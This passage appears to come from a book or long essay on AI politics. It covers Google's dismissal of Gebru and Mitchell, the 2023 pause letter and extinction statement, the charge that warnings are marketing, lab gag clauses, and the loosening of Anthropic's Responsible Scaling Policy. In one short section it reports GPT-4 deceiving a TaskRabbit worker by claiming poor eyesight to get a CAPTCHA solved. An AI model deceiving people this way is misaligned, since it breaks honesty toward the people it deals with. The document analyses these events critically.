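A union that wins recognition literally passes Gamson's first test. It might still fail the second, because Google could agree to discuss only pay, hours and holiday, the subjects covered by the bargaining it turned down in May.

### "Stochastic Parrots"

In 2020, two years after Maven, Google's best-known ethics researchers criticised large language models, which were much closer to the centre of its business. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led the company's Ethical AI team, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?* with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and others. Google was by then using a language model, BERT, on almost every search in English.

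Bender, Gebru and their co-authors argued that developers were making language models ever larger without asking whether the benefits outweighed the harms. They began with energy use, citing an earlier estimate that one especially wasteful way of developing a model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. They pointed out that people in poor countries would suffer most from global warming and were least likely to have a model that worked in their language.

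Their second concern was the training data. People who are young, male or from rich countries write a disproportionate share of the text on the internet, so a model trained on it absorbs their prejudices. Crude filters can make this worse. A filter that deletes any page containing a word from a list of obscenities also deletes pages where gay and transgender people write about their own lives. Nobody can find out what is wrong with a dataset that is too big to document.

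The title refers to their view that a language model strings words together according to how likely they are to occur together in its training text, without reference to what they mean, much as a parrot repeats sounds. Readers supply the meaning themselves and may trust fluent text that is false or bigoted. The paper recommended that developers consider the costs before building a model and collect only as much data as they could document.

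The parrot comparison no longer holds, at least as a prediction of what later models could do, since the same general approach has led to systems that prove new theorems. The points about data, energy and misplaced trust don't depend on that comparison, and a very capable model can still repeat the prejudices of its sources.

Google disagrees with Gebru and Mitchell about nearly every step in their departures. In November 2020, Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. She replied that she would remove her own name if they told her who had objected and how they had reached the decision, and that otherwise she would agree on a date to leave. She also wrote to an internal group of women researchers and their allies that the company's diversity work was achieving nothing. On December 2, Google told her that it accepted her resignation, effective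 immediately. Mitchell then used a script to search her own work email for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google locked Mitchell's account in January 2021 and dismissed her on February 19.

| | Google's account | Gebru's and Mitchell's account |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the paper | Reviewers needed two weeks and got one day | Colleagues found that nearly half of papers came in with a day's notice or less |
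| Its content | It ignored recent work on saving energy and reducing bias | The draft cited 128 works, and the conference had its own reviewers |
| Gebru's departure | She resigned | Google fired her |
| Mitchell's departure | She copied confidential documents and other employees' private data | She was collecting evidence of discrimination |

Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, gave the company's account of the review. If the colleagues' figures are right, Google seldom enforced its two-week rule, so lateness is a poor explanation for the demand to withdraw the paper. Whether Gebru resigned or was fired matters less than it seems, because she had threatened to leave in order to get an answer, and Google chose her departure over giving one. Reuters reported that same month that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on "sensitive topics" earlier in the year, and that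 in at least three cases it had asked researchers not to present its technology in a negative light.

More than 2,600 Google employees signed a letter supporting Gebru. Pichai apologised that her departure had led some staff to question their place at the company, but he did not apologise for the decision. In February 2021 Google put Marian Croak, a senior engineer, in charge of its work on responsible AI. It also promised clearer rules for reviewing papers, new procedures for sensitive departures and a link between executives' evaluations and diversity goals. Croak later said she would double her group to 200 researchers. Samy Bengio, Gebru's manager, resigned that April.

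Gebru and Mitchell had wanted to publish the paper under Google's name and learn who had tried to stop it, and none of this achieved either aim. In Gamson's terms the outcome was collapse, even though Google kept and expanded its work in their field. The paper came out in March 2021, with Mitchell listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" and a note that some authors' employer had required them to remove their names. The publicity brought it far more readers than it would otherwise have had.

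### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

After leaving Google, Gebru became one of the sharpest critics of the AI safety movement. She was already blaming it for the race to build AI in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022), two years before her paper with Torres. The wider charge, which many ethics researchers share, is that talk of extinction diverts attention, money and talent from people whom AI is already hurting. It is also said to suit the companies, because a disaster in the future asks nothing of the products they sell today. (Whether the warnings are simply marketing is a separate accusation, which became common in 2023.)

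The charge soon spread beyond Gebru's field. In June 2023 the journal *Nature* told its readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, by a writer who had helped to run Cambridge's centre for existential risk, quotes that line and asks why people should not care about both. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who resigned in October 2026 over Google's military contracts, makes the charge more concrete. She thinks attention to "rogue" models lets managers avoid responsibility for what they are choosing to do now, HR NEWS reports in *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*.

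Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested one part of the charge, that reading about catastrophe makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read five headlines and short introductions to news stories about AI as a threat to humanity. A second read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about the benefits of AI, and a control group read nothing. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how serious they would be.

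The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which people thought more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. In the second experiment, readers of the catastrophe headlines did rate the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

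This is good evidence that the public can worry about two dangers at once. But participants could give both dangers the top rating, whereas foundations have limited money and parliaments have time for only a few bills. The experiment also measured the effect of five headlines, not of years of news coverage or lobbying. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise chatbots, therefore treats the finding as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves open the questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

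To establish that AI safety drew funding away from present harms, critics need to show where the money would otherwise have gone. Much of it came from effective altruists, who had previously concentrated on global poverty and probably would not have paid for research on biased software instead. The charge is more plausible for politicians' attention, since a summit or hearing can cover only so many subjects. But *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) observes that rules aimed at current harms may also reduce existential risk. A law requiring companies to document their training data and test their models would be an example. The paper also accepts that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could well be distracting people from present harms.

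The two research communities have grown apart. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, December 2025) covers 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Roytburg and Miller sorted the papers by keywords and mapped who had written with whom. About 83 percent of collaborations were between researchers in the same field. A chain of at most five co-authorships connected 16.9 percent of pairs with one researcher from each field, compared with 21.5 percent when the field labels were shuffled at random.

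The gap is real, but narrower than the 83 percent figure suggests. By the same keyword method, 51 percent of authors in the network had published work that touched both fields. Co-authorship also does not measure who reads whom or explain why the camps separated. It is not evidence that safety took anything away from ethics, and the two fields were almost equal in size in this sample, with 2,874 papers purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics.

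### Why Google kept its safety researchers

The contrast between two groups of Google's staff seems to support the charge. The company lost both leaders of its Ethical AI team within three months, while DeepMind's safety team, which studied the risk of AI ending humanity, continued its work. No safety researcher at Google is known to have been dismissed in a comparable way during those years.

The simplest explanation is commercial. Gebru and Mitchell questioned whether Google should build larger language models while it was putting them into its main product. Safety researchers mostly studied systems that did not exist yet, so Google could agree with them without hurting its business. Some safety research was even useful to the business, such as the method of training on human judgements that later made ChatGPT possible.

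The two groups also had different protectors. DeepMind's safety researchers worked in London under founders who shared their fears and had negotiated some independence from Google's management. The Ethical AI team belonged to Google's main research division, where Samy Bengio supported Gebru but learned of her departure after his superiors had arranged it.

Google says it acted because of Gebru's ultimatum and her message to colleagues, and Mitchell's handling of documents. Their conduct can explain some of the harshness of the company's response, but Google ordered the paper withdrawn before any of it happened. Gebru and many of her supporters blame discrimination. She was one of the few Black women in Google's research division and had complained about how it treated people like her, a subject that safety researchers seldom raised in their work. It is not possible to tell from the public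 record how much her identity and complaints mattered to Google's decisions.

Turner's experience in 2026 helps distinguish between these explanations, because he was a safety researcher who objected to something Google was about to sell. If the company simply preferred his field, he should have done better than Gebru. He got no binding change to the contract, which supports the commercial explanation. But he criticised the company on its internal channels for months, wrote to its most senior people, and chose when to leave. Commercial interest alone does not explain why Google parted with Gebru so much sooner.

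## The 2023 extinction statement and the charge that it was marketing

Safety researchers could keep their jobs at Google while they studied machines that did not exist yet. The distinction between those future machines and existing products became harder to maintain after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and millions of people began using it. In the spring of 2023, the fear that AI could escape human control reached front pages and parliaments, and the heads of three leading labs publicly endorsed it. Critics soon accused them of spreading the fear to help their companies.

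### From the pause letter to the extinction statement

Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published an open letter in late March. Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter after consulting Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks at the University of Montreal. The pause would have affected a handful of companies and left existing products and most research alone. Since nobody could define "more powerful than GPT-4" exactly, the institute suggested a limit on the computing power used in training.

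The institute believed that the labs wanted a pause but feared losing ground to one another, and that a joint public commitment would allow them all to pause. More than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors signed within days. Elon Musk also signed, although he had registered his own AI company, xAI, that same month. The heads of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not sign, as Semafor noted in *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023).

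*Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (Meyer, 2023) reported that those three companies had little to say about the letter. Sundar Pichai would not commit Google to a pause, according to *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023). In May, Google announced that it was training a new model, Gemini. Altman told an audience at MIT in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI was therefore close to doing what the letter asked, but for its own reasons rather than as a concession.

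The letter also annoyed the ethics critics. Its first footnote cited "Stochastic Parrots", the paper Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell had lost their jobs at Google over. Gebru, Mitchell and Emily Bender replied that the harms came from what companies were already doing, and that regulators should make those companies open about their data and accountable for their products.

On May 1 the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, had left Google after a decade there. He told the paper that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or more, and no longer thought so. He had not signed the pause letter because he did not want to criticise Google or its competitors until he had resigned. (He also said that Google had acted responsibly.)

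Two weeks later Altman testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate. He proposed a new agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke their licences. He also proposed independent audits and safety tests, such as checking whether a model could copy itself. He asked the senators not to burden smaller companies or open-source developers. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to Congress to plead for regulation.

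On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei among them, but no leader of Meta.

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 |
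|---|---|---|
| Request | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Treat the risk of extinction as a global priority |
| Addressed to | All AI labs, then governments | Nobody in particular |
| Signatories from leading labs | A few researchers, but not the heads of OpenAI, Google or Microsoft | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and executives from Microsoft and Google |
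| Cost to a lab that complied | Six months or more of delay | None that anyone could measure |

Bengio and Russell signed both. The signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also show how far opinion had moved. Eric Horvitz signed, although his 2009 panel had been sceptical about any large-scale loss of control. So did Marian Croak, whom Google had put in charge of responsible AI after its dispute with Gebru.

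The lab heads signed a statement that committed them to nothing, which is a fair reason for suspicion. But the Center for AI Safety kept it vague deliberately, to make it easier for experts to voice concern about extinction risk and to see how many others shared it. Some of them would not have signed if the statement had proposed a specific remedy.

### An industry that talks about its own danger

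On the day the statement appeared, the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked whether it was a marketing ploy. The suspicion is natural, because industries accused of causing harm usually deny it. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) recalls that American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to ask for more research instead of fighting the scientific findings directly. He adds that the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe. AI executives stress that risk, and he concludes that they do so to make present harms look small. He doubts that they agreed on this in a secret meeting, and thinks they more likely saw how well the story worked.

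The contrast holds for only part of the industry. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped in 2018. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *Wired* in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven in a *New Yorker* profile that November. If talk of extinction were simply good for business, the companies with the most to sell should have joined in, although a start-up may gain more than Microsoft from appearing to own the most powerful technology in history.

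"Marketing" covers several accusations: that the warnings advertise the product, that they are meant to bring about rules that shut out competitors, and that they delay action on the harms AI does now. Each motive would lead companies to behave differently, so each accusation needs its own evidence.

### Does fear sell AI?

A warning that AI might end the world implies that AI is powerful, which can make the companies' products look impressive. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that, according to critics, the warning also raises the companies' valuations.

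Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) examines a well-known example from the safety report that accompanied GPT-4. OpenAI reported that the model claimed to have poor eyesight to get a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out of websites. OpenAI left out the testers' prompts and interventions, which made the model seem more independent than it was. Frightened readers then repeated the story without being paid to. The Future of Life Institute cited it within weeks as evidence of danger, although it mentioned that someone had prompted the model.

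The omission shows that a frightening story can exaggerate what a product does. It is much weaker evidence that Altman did not believe in the danger. He had expressed fear of AI on his blog and to Musk before OpenAI was founded, although he may have had a motive for telling Musk, who already feared AI and whose money he wanted.

As OpenAI grew, Altman talked about extinction less. He said in November 2023 that he did not think "we're all going to go extinct", and his 2024 essay on the coming age of AI does not mention the possibility. This is some evidence against the marketing charge, because if fear attracted customers, OpenAI had a reason to keep using it. But a new company may need drama to raise money, while one with millions of customers needs to reassure them. Altman could have believed the warnings and toned them down under commercial pressure, or he could have used them as a sales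 pitch and then changed it.

The evidence for a gain in recruitment is better. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that the labs are afraid their staff will come to see them as the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire the people they need. He says Anthropic markets itself as the good guys. Few people can build frontier models and many of them worry about AI, so a lab that shares their fear has an advantage over one that dismisses it. That advantage comes from looking careful as well as powerful, and it gives a company a commercial reason to talk about extinction even if its leaders are sincere.

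Frightening the public can also backfire. The Capital Brief opinion piece *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* points out that the heads of AI companies told people their products could be as dangerous as nuclear war and now seem baffled that people believe them.

### Andreessen's bootleggers

The best-known version of the second accusation came from Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and co-founder of the web browser company Netscape. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published a week after the extinction statement, he applied Bruce Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists to AI. In his account, the Baptists were people who sincerely feared the technology, and the bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of government-approved AI companies, protected from start-ups and open-source software. He thought that the Baptists were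 naive and that the bootleggers usually got what they wanted.

Andreessen also dismissed the danger itself, arguing that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it has no will of its own. Arthur Samuel had made a similar argument to Norbert Wiener in 1960. The answer to both is that a machine can do harm without wanting anything.

Andreessen's suspicion about motive had a better basis, since Altman had asked for licences three weeks earlier and OpenAI could afford the tests and lawyers that a licence would require. But Andreessen also had a financial interest, because his firm invests in the start-ups that would have found a licence most expensive. Yandle's theory therefore applies to opponents of regulation as well as its supporters.

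OpenAI's later conduct does not look much like cartel-building, because a company that wanted to shut out competitors should welcome costly rules that apply to everyone. *TIME* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had instead lobbied officials in Brussels to lighten the European Union's AI Act, partly by arguing that its general-purpose models were not high-risk in themselves. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. By then, Chinese laboratories were giving away capable models, and a licensing system would have been more useful against competitors than in 2023.

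Altman therefore praised regulation while it was hypothetical and resisted it as it became more likely. This supports the charge that he was insincere about regulation, which is different from being insincere about the danger. It also suggests that the companies mainly wanted protection from governments. Wiblin makes a similar complaint about Anthropic. He reports that in 2026 it quietly circulated a draft federal bill that would have made it very hard for regulators to halt a dangerous model and overridden many state laws.

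Secrecy may have done more than licensing to hold back competitors. In 2023 OpenAI refused to publish GPT-4's size, training data or design, citing both competition and safety. Louise Matsakis, who co-wrote the Semafor article, complained that research had become more opaque under the culture of "AI Safety" and that the models were harder for outsiders to study. Secrecy can be a sensible precaution, but it also lets a company guard a commercial advantage without admitting it.

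### Discrimination, deepfakes and the AI Act

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in March 2023 that the pause letter described a speculative risk and made real problems harder to address. Critics were still making this accusation in the BBC's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them* (2026), where they said that fear of an apocalypse helps companies by distracting people from damage already under way. One of them, Bender, mentioned environmental destruction and exploited labour, according to the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

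Kayser-Bril offers evidence about politicians, whom the headline experiments by Hoes and Gilardi could not test. A 2021 European Commission document did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement in a speech and moments later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had accepted. Kayser-Bril says von der Leyen pushed to weaken much of the AI Act a few months later.

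The speech is good evidence that the statement changed how a powerful politician talked about AI. The evidence that the statement helped weaken the Act is poorer. The European Parliament voted for a strict version two weeks after the statement came out, and the law that took effect in 2024 bans some present abuses, such as social scoring, and regulates software that screens job applicants. Lawmakers who feared catastrophe added duties for the most capable models without replacing these rules. In November 2025, more than two years after the speech, the Commission proposed delaying and trimming the Act, saying this would simplify rules and help European companies compete.

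Executives may still have hoped to distract regulators. The European record shows only that they did not prevent the law.

### What employees may say

If the labs wanted the public to fear extinction, they should be glad to let their researchers talk about it. But Hinton felt he had to resign before he could do so. William Saunders, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in February 2024, told TIME that giving an interview might cost him shares worth millions of dollars, because he had signed an agreement not to criticise the company.

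OpenAI withdrew those terms, but two years later Google DeepMind's staff in London found similar ones in their contracts. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* explains that the clause bars them from criticising Google for life. Some staff feared that it would stop them warning the public about AI. At the end of October 2026 a Google executive told them that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Google has removed the lifetime ban from new contracts but has not changed existing ones. According to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*, British law already overrides such a clause when a worker reports a crime or a danger to health and safety, but one employee told the *Washington Post* that an unenforceable ban can still intimidate people.

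Informal pressure probably matters as much as contracts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says on Substack that current lab employees avoid discussing extinction in public mainly because of their companies' culture, and sometimes because they lack permission, especially at Anthropic. He argues that companies using fear of extinction as marketing would not censor their staff on the subject. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off the accusations of September 2026, wrote that executives soften their language for the press and express more fear in private, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026).

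These accounts are strong evidence against the idea that the labs want as much fear as possible, but they don't rule out that a company wants to control the message. A chief executive who warns that AI in general could be catastrophic makes his company sound important and responsible, while an employee who says the company is careless damages it. A company could consistently encourage general warnings and punish criticism of itself. The contracts in London and at OpenAI forbade criticism of the employer, not discussion of extinction.

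Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, published interviews with twelve current and former lab employees. SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* says that two of them put the chance of human extinction at one in ten or more. The interviews have a related weakness. Palisade admits that it found the interviewees through its own contacts and that safety teams are over-represented. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, advised viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her.

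### An old idea can be useful to new companies

The crudest accusation is that the heads of AI companies invented the danger. Katja Grace (2026), in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, answers it with a year-by-year account of her own life. In 2008 she wrote to Eliezer Yudkowsky to ask why she should worry about AI, and in 2009, the year before DeepMind opened, she moved in with people who were worried about it. In 2014 she co-founded AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. In 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded, the project surveyed AI researchers, and their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5 percent.

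Her memoir is one person's account, but public records confirm its outline. Turing and Wiener had also published the central worry more than half a century before any of these companies existed. AI Impacts' newer survey shows that the worry extends well beyond chief executives. Among the 1,489 researchers who answered in December 2024, the median estimate was a 10 percent chance that AI would end humanity or permanently and severely weaken it, SMARTmania reports. Only about a tenth of those invited replied, and worried people may have been more likely to.

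One reader of Grace's post accepted that nobody had invented the risk to promote a company but could not rule out that executives were using it for that purpose. Another pointed out that people seldom hold beliefs that are very bad for their income. Since the heads of all three leading labs talk about the danger, believing in it may be less inconvenient for them than it looks. A company can gain from fear of a risk it did not invent, even if its warnings are accurate, as a firm that sells flood barriers gains from fear of floods.

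Grace's dates show where the idea came from, but not why executives repeat it. Part of the reason is that people who think AI will transform the world are more likely both to found AI companies and to fear the result. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian MPs that the companies might sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, but were mostly desperate for someone to step in and defuse a race that scared them, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Cal Newport, a computer scientist, has no stake in making the warnings look credible, since he thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale. But he too believes that the companies' faith in such ideas is real and drives much of their irresponsible behaviour, as he writes in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*.

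An executive's motive also doesn't determine whether the danger is real. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that Yudkowsky co-wrote, makes this point in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders* and advises studying the technology instead of the press releases.

### Meetings but no pause

The lab heads who signed the extinction statement already had access to governments before it came out, because they ran important companies. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic went to the White House on May 4, 2023, and they and Hassabis met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, on May 24. In July, after the statement, the White House announced voluntary promises from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, to test their models before release and let outside experts take part. In November, Britain held an international summit on AI safety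 at Bletchley Park, which Tegmark, Musk and the lab heads attended, and announced a government institute to test advanced models.

None of the leading labs agreed to the pause. More than 30,000 people had signed the letter by September 2023, when Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected it to stop the companies. He said executives were caught in a "race to the bottom" that no company could leave on its own. The letter was meant to solve that problem, but no company could be sure the others would comply, and no government ordered a pause.

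By Gamson's tests, the pause campaign ended in co-optation, because its organisers got invitations but the labs kept training models. The extinction statement is harder to judge because it called for extinction risk to be made a priority without making any demand that a company could refuse. It was also unusual as a protest because some of its signatories ran the companies that would have had to change. Governments did give the subject more attention, money and staff.

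## Anthropic and the safety rules companies write for themselves

The pause letter failed partly because no lab could be sure that its rivals would stop too. In September 2023, six months after the letter, Anthropic promised to pause on its own if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It withdrew most of that promise in February 2026, again because of its rivals.

### Founders who left OpenAI

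Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI until the end of 2020, when he and several colleagues left because they were worried about the company's approach to safety. They founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation and raised their early money largely from people who shared their fears. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* lists Jaan Tallinn among the first investors. He led a $124 million round in May 2021, in which Dustin Moskovitz also took part. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried led a $580 million round, most of it from his companies. After his exchange collapsed, its administrators sold the stake for more than $1.3 billion to help repay customers.

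The personal ties were just as close. Holden Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband, once shared a home with Dario Amodei, according to The Standard's *Effective Altruism*, although Dario says he does not belong to the movement. Amazon and Google later supplied far larger sums, along with the computers Anthropic runs on.

### The Race to the Top

Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* why people worried about AI should build it. He thinks the size of the risk depends on developers' choices, so a careful company could lower the total risk, but only if other companies copied it. He calls the way this might happen the "Race to the Top".

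If an engineer with several job offers chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice it has adopted, Amodei asks the engineer to tell the other companies why. He says that once a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

Labs compete hard for recruits who worry about AI, so it is plausible that they would copy a rival's safety practices to avoid losing them. But a lab will do this only if copying hurts it less than losing the recruits would. It might publish a safety policy to win ten good engineers, but it would hardly give up a year's lead for them.

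Amodei admits to a tension in the strategy. A leading company has more influence over the others, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin has listed signs that Anthropic has resolved this tension in favour of speed, including computing deals worth $500 billion and a remark by the company that "you can't do safety from second place". In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz sets this list beside Amodei's reply, which names choices that cost the company money: delaying its Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China and aggressively filtering questions about biology. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial but thinks that circumstances forced several of these choices.

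The remark about second place is also stronger than Amodei's own view. In a footnote to his essay, he says that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that is behind. If so, Anthropic could stay slightly behind, keeping part of its influence while doing less to speed up the field. Nobody has measured how much influence it would lose.

The events of 2022 suggest that a company can speed up AI releases even when it holds back its own product. Anthropic had a chatbot ready that summer but chose not to release it, partly to avoid starting a race. The rumour of a launch was still enough to make OpenAI rush out ChatGPT.

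### How a safety framework works

Anthropic's main attempt to set an example was its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the first safety framework from a frontier lab. In it, Anthropic promised that if a model gained certain dangerous abilities, the company would put stricter safeguards in place before going further.

Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, an idea borrowed from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the chatbots of the time, and Level 3 covered models that could, for example, substantially help someone with modest resources make a biological weapon. The higher levels were largely undefined because the company did not yet know what safeguards such models would need.

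The procedure had four steps:

- name the dangerous abilities and set a threshold for each
- test models regularly as they grow, with a margin for error
- put the safeguards for the next level in place before a model crosses the threshold
- if the safeguards are not ready, stop

The last step gave Anthropic an incentive to follow the others. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as writing that the system required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. The pledge made safety work a condition of the next launch, so managers who wanted the launch had a reason to fund that work.

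Anthropic's safety policy worked at least once. In May 2025 the company began using its Level 3 safeguards, including classifiers, which are separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and block material about weapons. Anthropic (2026) says that the policy pushed the company to develop better classifiers and that the cost was reasonable.

The tests meant to show when the if-then promises applied were less successful. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't show that a model could help a novice make a weapon in a real laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Anthropic prudently applied the safeguards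 anyway, but found that its uncertainty made it hard to argue that other companies and governments should act.

### From one company to sixteen

OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Anthropic credits its own example, and the timing is consistent with that. But the other labs faced pressure from the British government as well as from recruits and customers. The government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit in November 2023.

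Governments then spread the idea. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung and the Chinese firm Zhipu, promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company was to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable and explain how it would stay below it. If it could not reduce a risk enough, it would not develop or deploy the model. No government could enforce these promises, and several signatories missed the deadline. Legislators later adopted part of the practice. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, these frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

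In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies on the promises they had made to the Biden administration from July 2023 onwards. They broke the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and gave credit for what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, while the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. The average there was 17 percent, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

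A company that scored zero in this study may still have good security that it does not disclose, and some secrecy about security is sensible. But the public cannot tell whether such a company is keeping its promise.

The Future of Life Institute grades companies more broadly, using a panel of outside experts. In December 2025 it gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies grades in the D range. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe, the danger Anthropic was founded to prevent. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, which may make its grades harsh, and its co-founder Tallinn invested in Anthropic, which got the highest score. Still, Anthropic did better than most of its rivals, which supports a modest version of Amodei's theory.

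### What happened to the promise to pause

Anthropic had revised its policy several times before 2026. In October 2024 it kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but replaced tests chosen in advance with a general requirement to show that a model was far enough from a threshold. It also extended the time between full assessments from three months to six. That version allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones. OpenAI added a similar clause to its own framework in 2025.

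The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records two further changes in the spring of 2025. In March the company dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level before it reached the level below. In May, the month Level 3 came into use, it dropped the requirement that Level 3 security stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from outsiders misusing it. That argument is reasonable, but relaxing a standard just as it takes effect makes it hard for outsiders to know whether the company would ever let the standard stop it.

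The February 2026 revision went much further. Anthropic listed what it would do alone separately from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved the most demanding safeguards to the industry list. It still promised to delay, but only under certain conditions.

| | Policy of September 2023 | Policy of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Pause if safeguards are not ready | Delay until there is a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
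| All close competitors have strong safeguards | Pause if safeguards are not ready | Delay until Anthropic's safeguards are at least as good |
| A careless competitor is close | Pause if safeguards are not ready, except in an extreme emergency | No promise to delay, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" it |

The last row matters most because it describes the situation that people who worry about a race expect. The promises in the first two rows apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

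Anthropic's reason is that the danger to the world depends on every developer. If one careful lab stops while careless ones continue, the careless labs set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. One executive told *TIME* that promises by a single company made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic also blamed a political climate that had turned against regulation. It pointed out that no company can currently achieve some of the security Anthropic had once imagined, which would be enough to stop the world's best state hackers.

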